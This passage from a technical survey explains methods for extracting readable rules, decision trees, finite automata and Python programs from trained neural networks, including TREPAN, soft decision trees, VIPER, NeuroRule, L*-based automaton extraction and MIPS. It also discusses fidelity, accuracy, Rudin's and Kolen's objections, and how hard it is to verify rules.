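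3. Choose a split. It finds the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries to extend it into an M-of-N condition. It can add a condition and keep M the same, turning "2 of a, b" into "2 of a, b, c", or add a condition and raise M by one.
4. Test each new branch. TREPAN queries the network until it is 95% confident that at least 95% of the cases in the branch get the same answer. If they do, the branch ends there.
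5. Pick the next node to split. Most tree learners finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN goes to the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A node with a reach of 10% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so it comes before one with a reach of 40% and a fidelity of 90%, which scores 0.04.
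6. Stop when the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

TREPAN also limits reuse of a feature across M-of-N splits on the same path. Without this limit, creating a case that meets all the path's conditions could become a hard satisfiability problem.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of Congress by their votes. The table gives their results on test cases, with C4.5 trained directly on the data for comparison.

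| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were small, with 9 to 12 internal nodes on average, while C4.5's had 155 on the protein-coding task. But TREPAN's nodes are more complicated, and on the other three tasks its trees contained more conditions in total than C4.5's. Craven and Shavlik used these counts to measure comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

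On promoters, the tree agreed with the correct answer more often than it agreed with the network. In the published figures, the network was wrong on 9.4% of cases, the tree was wrong on 12.4%, and the two disagreed on 14.3%. Because there are only two classes, they must have been wrong together on (9.4 + 12.4 − 14.3) / 2 = 3.75% of cases, so the tree repeated about 40% of the network's mistakes. The same calculation gives about 83% for voting and 90% for heart disease. TREPAN's trees can therefore be a fair guide to a network's errors, though this varies a lot from task to task. They repeated a larger share of those errors than rules read from the weights, for which Towell and Shavlik found 10% and 31%.

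Some of the variation may come from the queries. TREPAN draws each feature separately, ignoring correlations between features, so in a loan dataset it could generate a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of employment. The network will still produce an output for this applicant, and TREPAN may use part of its small tree to describe such outputs.

Querying also has a more basic limit, which is that it can miss rare exceptions. Suppose a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs gives the same answer to every combination but one. A learner that tries 1,000 of the 1,048,576 combinations has about a 0.1% chance of finding the exception, and the other answers give no sign that it exists. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) notes that learning decision trees from queries is hard, and presents an algorithm that converts networks into trees in polynomial time by also using their internal structure.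 Methods that only query the network are widely applicable, but they ignore information that could make extraction easier.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, thought it wise to give up on explaining a deep network through its hidden units. They proposed using the network to train a decision tree that mimics its answers "but works in a completely different way".

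An ordinary decision tree asks about one feature at a time and sends each case down exactly one branch. In a soft decision tree, every node looks at all the inputs and gives a probability for each branch. The probability of going right is

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Because every quantity in the tree is graded, the usual training method for networks can adjust the whole tree at once.

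Frosst and Hinton classify a case using the leaf it is most likely to reach. The explanation is the list of weighted sums, or filters, along the path to that leaf. Averaging over all the leaves is slightly more accurate, but the explanation would then have to include every filter in the tree.

They trained the trees on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's predictions. A prediction carries more information than a label because it gives a probability for every answer, so it can show that a particular 3 looks rather like an 8. The table shows the accuracies they reported.

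| Task | Network | Distilled tree | Tree trained on the data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Outcome of Connect 4 games, from the position | not reported | 80.60% | 78.63% |

Learning from the network helped on every task, but the trees still fell well short of the networks' accuracy. On digits, the distilled tree made about four times as many mistakes as its network. Frosst and Hinton gave no fidelity figures, but two classifiers must disagree on at least as large a share of cases as the difference between their accuracies. The digit tree therefore disagreed with its network on at least 2.45% of the images, and the letter tree with its networks on at least 14.9% of the letters.

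Some of the filters make sense when displayed as pictures, but they are hard to read as numbers. Digit images in this dataset have 784 pixels and the tree had eight levels, so one explanation consists of eight filters with 6,272 weights in total. In a smaller tree, one node only had to tell 3s from 8s, and its filter responded to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The top filter of the Connect 4 tree separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. Frosst and Hinton present this as something they learned about the game from the tree. The network may not separate games this way, since they designed the tree to work differently.

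### What fidelity measures

Let N(x) be the network's answer to a case x, R(x) the rules' answer and h(x) the correct one. In Zhou's definitions, slightly rearranged,

fidelity = the probability that R(x) = N(x)

accuracy = the probability that R(x) = h(x)

for a case x drawn from the test set. The test set matters a great deal. Change it, and the same rules can have a very different fidelity to the same network.

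A network that monitors a power plant might raise an alarm in 100 of 1,000,000 cases. The single rule "never raise an alarm" misses every alarm but agrees with the network in the other 999,900 cases, so its fidelity is 99.99%. Because it is so short, it also scores extremely well on the usual measure of comprehensibility. A second set of rules that raises all 100 alarms, plus 900 that the network does not raise, has a lower fidelity of 99.91% but is far more useful to anyone who wants to know when the network will raise an alarm. If half of the test cases were alarms, the first rule's fidelity would drop to 50%.

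Extraction methods can have the same problem. With the settings above, TREPAN may end a branch with the answer "no alarm" even if the network raises an alarm in 4% of the cases that reach it. Even a large test set can miss rare disagreements. If the rules and the network agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn cases, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. In the power plant example, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no alarms.

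The problem is worse when decisions follow one another. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) shows this with a simple game. A player starts in the middle of a corridor. The best strategy is to walk left and turn down just before the end to reach the largest prize. A prize less than one point smaller is at the right-hand end. A player who always goes left matches the best player everywhere except at the turning, but misses the prize and gets nothing. One who always goes right gets nearly the maximum, despite disagreeing with the best player almost everywhere. Counting agreements therefore ranks the player who gets nothing above the one who gets nearly the maximum.

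Reporting fidelity separately for each of the network's answers can avoid some of this, since the rule "never raise an alarm" would then score 0% on alarms. The measure can also be weighted toward the cases where disagreement does the most harm. Both methods require someone to decide what matters before measuring, and neither helps with kinds of input missing from the test set.

### The dilemma between fidelity and accuracy

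Most researchers in the 1990s wanted extracted rules to be both faithful and accurate. Zhou pointed out in 2004 that these aims conflict whenever the network makes a mistake. If the network misclassifies a test case, adjusting the rules to correct the mistake makes them more accurate but less faithful. Perfectly faithful rules are exactly as accurate as the network, so if rules are more accurate than the network, increasing their fidelity must eventually reduce their accuracy. Zhou had encountered this conflict in an algorithm he had published with colleagues. One configuration produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, another did the reverse, and the four usual criteria gave no basis for choosing between them.

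He resolved the dilemma by separating two goals. If the aim is an accurate, readable classifier, the network is only a tool for producing it, so fidelity should not count. If the aim is to understand the network, accuracy should not count.

Fidelity and accuracy conflict in only a few cases when the network is good. If a network is right 95% of the time, perfectly accurate rules still have a fidelity of 95%. But the remaining 5% are the network's mistakes, which a safety engineer most wants to know about, and an average over all cases can easily hide whether the rules reproduce them.

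### Rudin's objection

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to explaining black boxes when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, since one could use the explanation instead. Any explanation that can't replace the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust it. She recommends building an interpretable model from the start.

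Rudin adds that even close agreement does not show that an explanation uses the same information as the model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and that COMPAS seems to use them in a nonlinear way. A simple model that includes race could therefore match the scores even if COMPAS does not use race itself. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

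For any single decision, a bank could run both the network and the rules, and withhold the explanation when they disagree. This makes the 10% less worrying, although the rules may still agree with the network for different reasons. The rules proved by Thrun's interval analysis avoid both problems, but they cover only part of the input space. They hold even for unusual inputs that lack the normal correlations between features, so a rule that relied on such a correlation could not be proved.

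The other reply is that replacing a black box with an interpretable model may reduce accuracy. Rudin denies that it generally does, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She says she has never found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. But she concedes that interpretable models can take much more expertise and computation to build, and that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision. It is also harder to say what would count as interpretable in vision, though she thinks some forms of interpretability can be built in without losing accuracy. The results on digits and letters show how much accuracy can be lost by replacing a network with a particular kind of tree, although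 a better choice of interpretable model might lose less.

Rule extraction can also help people follow Rudin's advice. TREPAN's trees and the soft decision trees were both more accurate than similar trees trained on the data alone. Someone who wants a readable model may therefore get a more accurate one by training a network, extracting the model from it and discarding the network. Rudin's objection applies to people who keep using the network and treat the extracted model as an explanation of it.

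### Replacing the network with a verified tree

VIPER, which Bastani and colleagues proposed in 2018, extracts a decision tree from a neural network to replace it. They trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. Proving anything about what such a network will do is slow or infeasible, so they verified the trees instead and proposed using them as the controllers.

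A tree trained only on games the network has played will do badly once it makes a mistake, because it then faces situations the network never got into. An earlier method, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the tree play, recording what the network would have done in each situation and retraining the tree on all the data so far. VIPER also weights each situation by the difference between the total reward expected from following the network and the total reward expected from making the worst possible move and then following the network. Training then concentrates on situations where a wrong move would lose a lot of reward and mostly ignores those where the choice of move matters little.

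For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. The trees received the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's movements as numbers, so they did not have to process images.

Bastani and colleagues then built a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off walls and the player must never miss it. The network played perfectly in 50 test games, and so did a tree with only 31 nodes. Because they knew the game's physics, they could express the claim that the tree never loses as a logical formula and check it with an automatic theorem prover. The prover found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle could swing back and forth and miss. Examining this case, they found a region where the tree made a clearly bad move, and they corrected it by adding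 one node at the top. The prover then confirmed that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and its vertical speed is within set limits. Each proof took less than five seconds.

The original network didn't lose in the case that defeated the tree, so the tree had misrepresented the network where it mattered and failed as an explanation. It could still replace the network, and since Bastani and colleagues no longer needed the network, they could repair the tree without worrying about fidelity. The repaired tree had a guarantee that the network lacked, because they had no way of knowing whether the network would lose from some other position.

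The tree was also much faster to check. For full Pong, calculating how far the inputs could change before the tree's move changed took under 2.9 seconds for each of five situations. Reluplex, a tool for verifying networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same situations with a comparable network and had not finished the fifth after an hour. It also gave a less precise answer.

A tree that a computer can check quickly may still be too large for a person to follow. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through deep VIPER trees, even though one can always compute the rules behind a decision. VIPER's trees may also be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they are much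 smaller than DAGGER's but do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

### Rules that outperform their network

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) claim in *NeuroRule* that extracted rules can generalise better than the network they came from. Their system shares its name with an extraction method from the 1990s but is otherwise unrelated. It starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by recombining and mutating them, favouring those that agree most often with the network. The paper calls this agreement accuracy, but in Zhou's terms it is fidelity. A rule can compare a feature with a number or with another feature. When several rules apply to a case, each adds a weight to its own answer, and the system chooses the answer with the largest total. A second version of the system also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

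They tested NeuroRule on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes, using networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. For each dataset, they trained the network on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range of cases, and tested it separately on patients with extreme values. The networks were usually the most accurate on ordinary patients. The table shows the results for patients with extreme values, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the smallest share of these patients on which the rules and the network could have disagreed, given their accuracies.

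| Dataset and training range | Network accuracy | NeuroRule accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 15.0% |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 88.7% | 93.8% | 5.1% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 5.4% |
| Heart disease, 80% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 5.2% |
| Heart disease, 90% | 74.4% | 84.4% | 10.0% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 13.8% |
| Diabetes, 80% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 0.8% |
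| Diabetes, 90% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 0.9% |
| Diabetes, 95% | 71.7% | 70.8% | 0.9% |

The rules did better than the network in seven of the nine comparisons. This is a reason to use them instead of the network on unusual patients, but it also proves that they don't describe how the network behaves on those patients. Of 1,000 patients like those in the first row, the network would misclassify 241 and the rules 91. A doctor who used the rules to predict the network's output would therefore be wrong about at least 150 patients whom the rules would diagnose correctly and the network would misdiagnose. The more accurate the rules are on new inputs, the less they can reveal about the network's failures. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that black-box systems "can, in fact, be made explainable", but they give no fidelity figures for test cases, and their best results count against that conclusion.

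They suggest that the network helps by smoothing out noise in the original labels, so that the rules pick up general principles. A comparison in their own tables casts doubt on how much the network contributes. EVOTER, the system NeuroRule builds on, evolves the same kind of rules directly from the labelled data. NeuroRule beat EVOTER on extreme patients in eight of nine comparisons when neither system favoured short rules, but in only four when both did. EVOTER's short rules also beat the network itself in seven of nine, although they were evolved without it. Shortness therefore seems to explain most of the good performance on extreme patients.

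Favouring short rules made them easier to read. The average number of conditions in a NeuroRule set fell from 39–197 to 1.5–14, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. But on breast cancer with the 80% range, the short rules were 92.5% accurate on extreme patients while the network was 75.9% accurate, so their fidelity there was at most 83.4%.

In a last experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed that the training data was no longer available. They generated random inputs within the range of each feature, recorded the same network's answers and evolved new rules from them. Although only the inputs had changed, the new rules were less accurate on ordinary patients in all nine comparisons. For heart disease with the 80% range, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. Kodavanti and colleagues suspect that the network gives poor answers in regions where it had little training data, and that the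 rules copied those answers. If so, the new rules may well have described the network better in those regions than the earlier rules did.

### How hard it is to check a rule

Sampling can't show that a rule always holds, so one might try to prove it. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) works out how hard this is for M-of-N rules and three other kinds. Propositional rules put limits on single inputs, such as "if income is above 30,000". Oblique rules put limits on weighted sums of inputs. Monotonicity rules state that if the network gives a particular answer, changing certain inputs in a given direction won't change that answer.

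Most of the results are for networks with the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For these networks, deciding whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for all four kinds. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that one can check quickly, and the complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known method solves them quickly in every case.

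The short proof of a "no" answer relies on the fact that each ReLU unit either passes on its total or outputs zero. Once we know which units do which, the whole network reduces to a linear function, and a linear program can find an input that breaks the rule, if there is one. But there may be very many combinations to try. The small networks in the NeuroRule experiments have 48 hidden units, which in theory allow about 280 trillion combinations, although many of them can't occur.

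Checking even simple rules can be hard. In Wurm's proof for ReLU networks, the rule's condition only requires every input to lie between 0 and 1, and all the complexity is in the network. Checking rules is also co-NP-complete for Boolean networks, whose units output only 0 or 1 and whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. For these networks, the proof for propositional rules puts the hard problem in the rule's condition and works with any network, so it reveals less about networks themselves. The results leave open whether checking is as hard for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's analysis did so for sigmoid networks in the 1990s.

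Wurm also considers whole sets of rules. A set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if the rules leave only one possible output for every input. For propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules, deciding whether a set has either property is co-NP-hard. For monotonicity rules it is trivial. Sets of these rules are always consistent and never exhaustive, because any network that always gives the same output obeys all of them.

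The last theorem states that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can be an exhaustive description of a ReLU network only if the network's output is constant. These rules limit the output to a range or a fixed value over a whole region of inputs, so wherever the output varies smoothly within such a region, one can alter the network slightly without breaking any rule. This restricts networks that predict a quantity, such as a price or a dose, more than classifiers, which only choose between a few answers. A ReLU classifier has boundaries made of flat pieces, and a finite set of oblique rules can describe those exactly, though the set may need to be very large.

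## Finite automata and programs from recurrent networks

The networks discussed so far receive all their inputs at once. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries information from each step to the next. Its input may have any length, so rules about a fixed list of inputs can't describe it. Researchers have mostly described recurrent networks with finite automata and, more recently, with short programs.

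### States and automata

A recurrent network's memory is its state, the list of activations of its recurrent units. At each step the network computes a new state from the old one and the next symbol:

new state = f(old state, symbol)

The function f is the same at every step. After the last symbol, the network computes its answer from its final state, for instance by accepting the sequence if a particular unit's activation is above 0.5.

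A finite automaton works in the same way but has only finitely many states. To specify one, we need its states, the state it starts in, a table of transitions and a list of the states in which it accepts. This automaton accepts strings with an odd number of ones:

| State | After reading 0 | After reading 1 | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | No |
| Odd | Odd | Even | Yes |

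Parity of 20 inputs needed 524,288 "and" rules, but this automaton computes parity for strings of any length with two states and four transitions. In this field, a language is a set of strings, and a regular language is one that a finite automaton can recognise.

A network with a single recurrent unit can also track whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. Suppose its state s becomes σ(10s − 5) after a 0 and σ(5 − 10s) after a 1, where σ is the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If s starts at 0, reading a 1 takes it to 0.993 and another 1 takes it to 0.007. The state never returns to exactly 0, but it stays close to 0 or 1, so we can label states above 0.5 "odd" and those below it "even". Extraction methods look for such groupings in trained networks.

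### Dividing up the state space

*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992) described such a method. *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) explained it in more detail.

1. Divide the range of each unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of possible states into q^N cells.
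2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial state the automaton's first state.
3. Feed the network each possible symbol from there and see which cell it moves to. A cell not seen before becomes a new state of the automaton, and a familiar one only adds a transition.
4. Do the same for every new cell, always continuing from the first network state that reached it, until no new cells appear.
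5. Minimise the automaton with a standard algorithm, which merges states that give the same answers whatever symbols follow.

In Omlin and Giles's worked example, a network with two units and q = 3 has nine cells, and the search reaches six of them. The resulting automaton accepts exactly the strings without three consecutive 0s, a language that needs only four states.

Giles and colleagues tried the method on a randomly generated ten-state automaton that they had avoided looking at. They trained four networks on 1,000 strings, and three learned the task. Two of these networks yielded the same ten-state automaton, one of them for q = 2, 3 and 4, so the researchers correctly guessed that it was the original. The automaton made no mistakes on the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the networks made mistakes, usually on fewer than 1% of the strings.

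MofN's rules were sometimes more accurate than their networks too, but Giles and colleagues suggest a different cause here, that small errors build up in the network as it reads a long string. Suppose the parity network has weaker weights, and computes σ(3s − 1.6) after a 0 and σ(1.6 − 3s) after a 1. Reading a 1 takes the state from 0 to 0.83, but each 0 that follows lowers it, to 0.71, 0.63, 0.57, 0.53 and then 0.497. After 100000, the network wrongly answers "even". With q = 2, the extraction procedure misses this drift. A 0 takes the network from 0.83 to 0.71, which is in the same cell, so the procedure records a loop and doesn't follow the state any further. The extracted automaton therefore computes parity correctly for strings of any length, although the network can't.

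Omlin and Giles measured how much this matters. They trained 25 networks with eight units on each of five training sets, again using a ten-state automaton, and extracted automata with q from 2 to 10. The same network could produce several automata that classified all the training strings correctly, so they proposed taking the smallest. The table gives average error rates on 1,000 random strings of length 1,000.

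| Training strings | Networks | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 700 | 7.68% | 0.92% | 6.79% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 100 | 47.47% | 37.38% | 40.82% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

Choosing the smallest automaton is clearly a good way to recover the original language when there are enough training strings, but it is a poor way to describe the network. In the first row, the networks and their smallest automata must have disagreed on at least about 4.6% of the strings, and in nearly all of these disagreements the network was wrong. Omlin and Giles were trying to infer a grammar, so they compared the automata with the grammar and gave no figures for fidelity to the networks.

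The number of cells is also a problem. Eight units with q = 2 give 256 cells, and fifty units give about 10¹⁵. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) tested the method on networks with at least fifty units. It often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing within the limit of 1,000 seconds.

### Learning the automaton by queries

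Finding the smallest automaton that fits a given set of strings is NP-hard, but it becomes much easier if the learner can ask questions. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns a regular language in polynomial time by querying a teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given string is in the language. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher returns a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton misclassifies.

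L* treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that separates them. For odd parity, it begins with the empty string, which the teacher rejects. The teacher accepts "1", so it must lead to a different state. The strings "0" and "11" behave like the empty string, and "10" behaves like "1", so L* proposes the two-state automaton above. A counterexample would give L* a new continuation to test, and L* would add states.

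Weiss and colleagues used a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries only require running the network. Equivalence queries are much harder, because there are infinitely many strings to compare. To answer them approximately, they also divided the network's state space into cells, starting with a single cell covering all of it. The program then explored the cells and the proposed automaton in parallel, feeding both the same symbols, until it found one of two conflicts.

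- The network and the automaton may disagree about a string. The program returns that string to L* as a counterexample.
- One cell may correspond to two different states of the automaton. The program finds a continuation that separates those two states, adds it to the strings that led to the cell and runs the results through the network. If the automaton is wrong about any of them, the program returns that string as a counterexample. If the automaton is right, the cell was too large, so the program splits it and starts the exploration again.

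After a more aggressive first split, each split adds only one cell, so the number of cells doesn't explode with the number of units. Every counterexample is a string on which the network and the automaton actually disagree, so every state of the final automaton reflects a difference in the network's behaviour. But the program can miss differences and accept an automaton that is too simple. It once accepted a two-state automaton for a network trained on a five-state language.

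The method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for all seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small test cases. It recovered the exact target language in 36 of 54 experiments with random automata of five or ten states. These experiments used networks with up to 500 units per layer and a time limit of 30 seconds.

Extraction revealed errors in networks that had seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained one to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds.

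Another network had to accept strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, possibly repeated, with letters scattered among them. It too had perfect scores on its training and test sets. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed the correct automaton for this language, which has seven states. If the extraction had stopped there, a reader would have had a short, accurate description of the task and wrongly concluded that the network had learned it. After another 85 seconds of searching, the program found that the network wrongly accepted "aca11". By the time limit, the automaton had grown to 118 states and agreed with the network on more than 99.9% of the strings sampled at each length.

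A third automaton, for a network that recognised simple lists, reached 441 states. With eight symbols, it has 3,528 transitions, far too many to read through. These automata are large because they reproduce their networks' mistakes, which the small automata of the 1990s left out. For the email network, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states after about three minutes, but its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The counterexamples were still useful to an engineer, since each one is a specific error that anyone can check.

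State merging, like L*, avoids dividing the space in advance. It starts with many states and merges those that appear equivalent. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) adapted it to RNNs in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*. They report faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, and better results when the extraction had more data.

### Kolen's objection

All these methods return a finite automaton, whether or not the network works like one. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) argued that the discrete states may come from the way the observer measures the network.

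One problem concerns what a state is. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction by cells or clusters instead groups network states that are close together, even if their later outputs differ. In some systems, nearby states move apart exponentially. Kolen mentions a simple example that doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and drops the whole-number part. It outputs A if the number is below 1/3, B if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if it is above 2/3. Starting from 0.10 gives the outputs A, A, B, C, B, while starting from 0.11 gives A, A, B, C, C. Halving the distance between the starting points typically delays the difference by only one step, so no finite set of small cells can prevent it. An observer who sees only the cells will conclude that the system behaves randomly, although it is deterministic.

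Recurrent networks can also behave this way. Kolen built one with three units and started it from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01. After one step, all the points gave the same output. By the seventeenth step, some gave one output and some the other, and by the fiftieth, the points had spread over the whole region in which the network's state moves.

His other reason is that the choice of measurement can change the kind of machine the observer finds. Suppose a dot is on a spinning wheel, and at regular intervals we write "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's of nearly the same length, and the faster the wheel, the shorter the runs. The patterns from wheels of every speed form a language in which the number of l's must match the number of r's to within one. No finite automaton can recognise it, because the runs can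 be arbitrarily long and a finite number of states can't track their length. The language is context-free, the next class up from regular. If we divide the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce three runs that have to match, and the language becomes context-sensitive, one class higher. The timing of the measurements also matters, since a wheel sampled exactly once per turn gives the same letter every time. Kolen concluded that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts as equivalent to a finite automaton.

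The wheel example is a weaker objection to extraction than it first appears. Kolen gets a complex language only by combining the patterns from wheels of every speed, whereas one wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three patterns with two regions. The observer also has less freedom with a network that classifies strings, because its designers have already decided when it reads a symbol and what counts as accepting.

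The argument about nearby states is stronger, but it applies only to networks whose states move apart. In the parity network with strong weights, they move together. Two copies that start at 0.1 and 0.2 and read two 0s end up less than 0.003 apart. If the network starts at 0, any cut between 0.01 and 0.99 yields the same two states, so they are a property of the network and not of the observer's choice of cut. Giles and colleagues found something similar in a trained network. Once it had learned a four-state language, the minimised automaton had four states whichever q they used. But their ten-state experiment also produced automata that were all different and usually very large at other values of q, and the results from Omlin and Giles's networks also varied with q. So some trained networks have stable clusters, but one has to check each network for them. *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting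 Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks* adds that clustering methods limit the number of clusters or the search to save time, and that this may reduce fidelity.

Researchers have also forced the states to cluster. Zeng and colleagues replaced the graded activations with step functions in 1993, and Das and Mozer devised a network that forms clusters during training. Kolen replied that the states in Zeng's network cluster only in the sense that those of a digital circuit do, and that good algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. Both designs show that a network can be an automaton, but they don't establish whether an ordinary recurrent network is one.

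L* offers a better answer because it distinguishes states by their future outputs, which is the definition Kolen insisted on. Weiss and colleagues use cells only to search for counterexamples, so a bad choice of cells can make them miss a real state but can't create a false one. If a network has no finite description, the automaton keeps growing. This happened with networks trained on balanced parentheses, which no finite automaton can recognise at every depth of nesting. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton, up to a depth of eight. One of the networks then turned out to accept an unbalanced string, even though it classified all of its more than 44,000 training strings correctly. Other networks go beyond finite automata more successfully. Wiles, Blair and Bodén's *Representation Beyond Finite States* describes networks that learn to predict context-free and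 context-sensitive languages and generalise in ways that no finite automaton could.

Henrik Jacobsson accepted some apparent randomness and tried to describe it. His 2005 review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, defined the task as finding models that mimic the network "to a satisfactory degree", which is less than equivalence. His 2006 thesis, which has the same title, introduced CrySSMEx, an algorithm that extracts a series of increasingly detailed machines whose transitions can have probabilities. He reports that it works on large networks and even on chaotic systems. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici later applied a variant to a network trained to predict language, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. Such a machine can be a useful summary of a chaotic network, but the network itself is deterministic, and the probabilities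 describe what the observer can't see at that level of detail.

Kolen made one exception to his objection, for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then throw the network away. In that case, the network's actual dynamics may not matter. Zhou drew the same distinction ten years later, between extracting a good classifier and explaining a network.

### From networks to Python programs

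An automaton with thousands of states may be much shorter when written as a program. For example, an automaton that adds up numbers needs a separate state for every possible total, while a program can store the total in one variable. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, a method that automatically turns trained recurrent networks into Python programs in four stages.

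1. Train a small network. MIPS searches for the smallest network that performs the task with 100% accuracy on test data.
2. Simplify the weights. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, much as one can describe the same map with different coordinates. MIPS looks for coordinates in which the parts of the state interact as little as possible, then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.
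3. Make the state discrete. MIPS groups the network's states into clusters and tries to interpret these as bits or whole numbers. If a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for instance, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5, multiplied by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2.
4. Find formulas. The network is now a lookup table, and MIPS searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce it and inserts them into a Python loop.

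For a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters. These corresponded to the four combinations of two bits, the digit to write and the digit to carry. The resulting program was the addition with carrying taught at school, and Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to prove it correct for all binary numbers. The network's own state could still drift on numbers longer than those tested, as in the weak parity network.

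The second stage shows how much readability can depend on the choice of coordinates. One network had to output the sum of the last five numbers. Without simplification, MIPS produced a program with five variables and update formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480, and few people would guess what it does. After simplification, the program stored the last five numbers and added them up, which is easy to understand.

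Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks involving lists of bits or whole numbers, and it solved 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30 when asked to write the programs from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Fourteen of the 32 tasks MIPS solved required only copying a number from the list or adding numbers up. The benchmark included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so MIPS failed on nearly half of the tasks despite having a perfectly accurate network for each.

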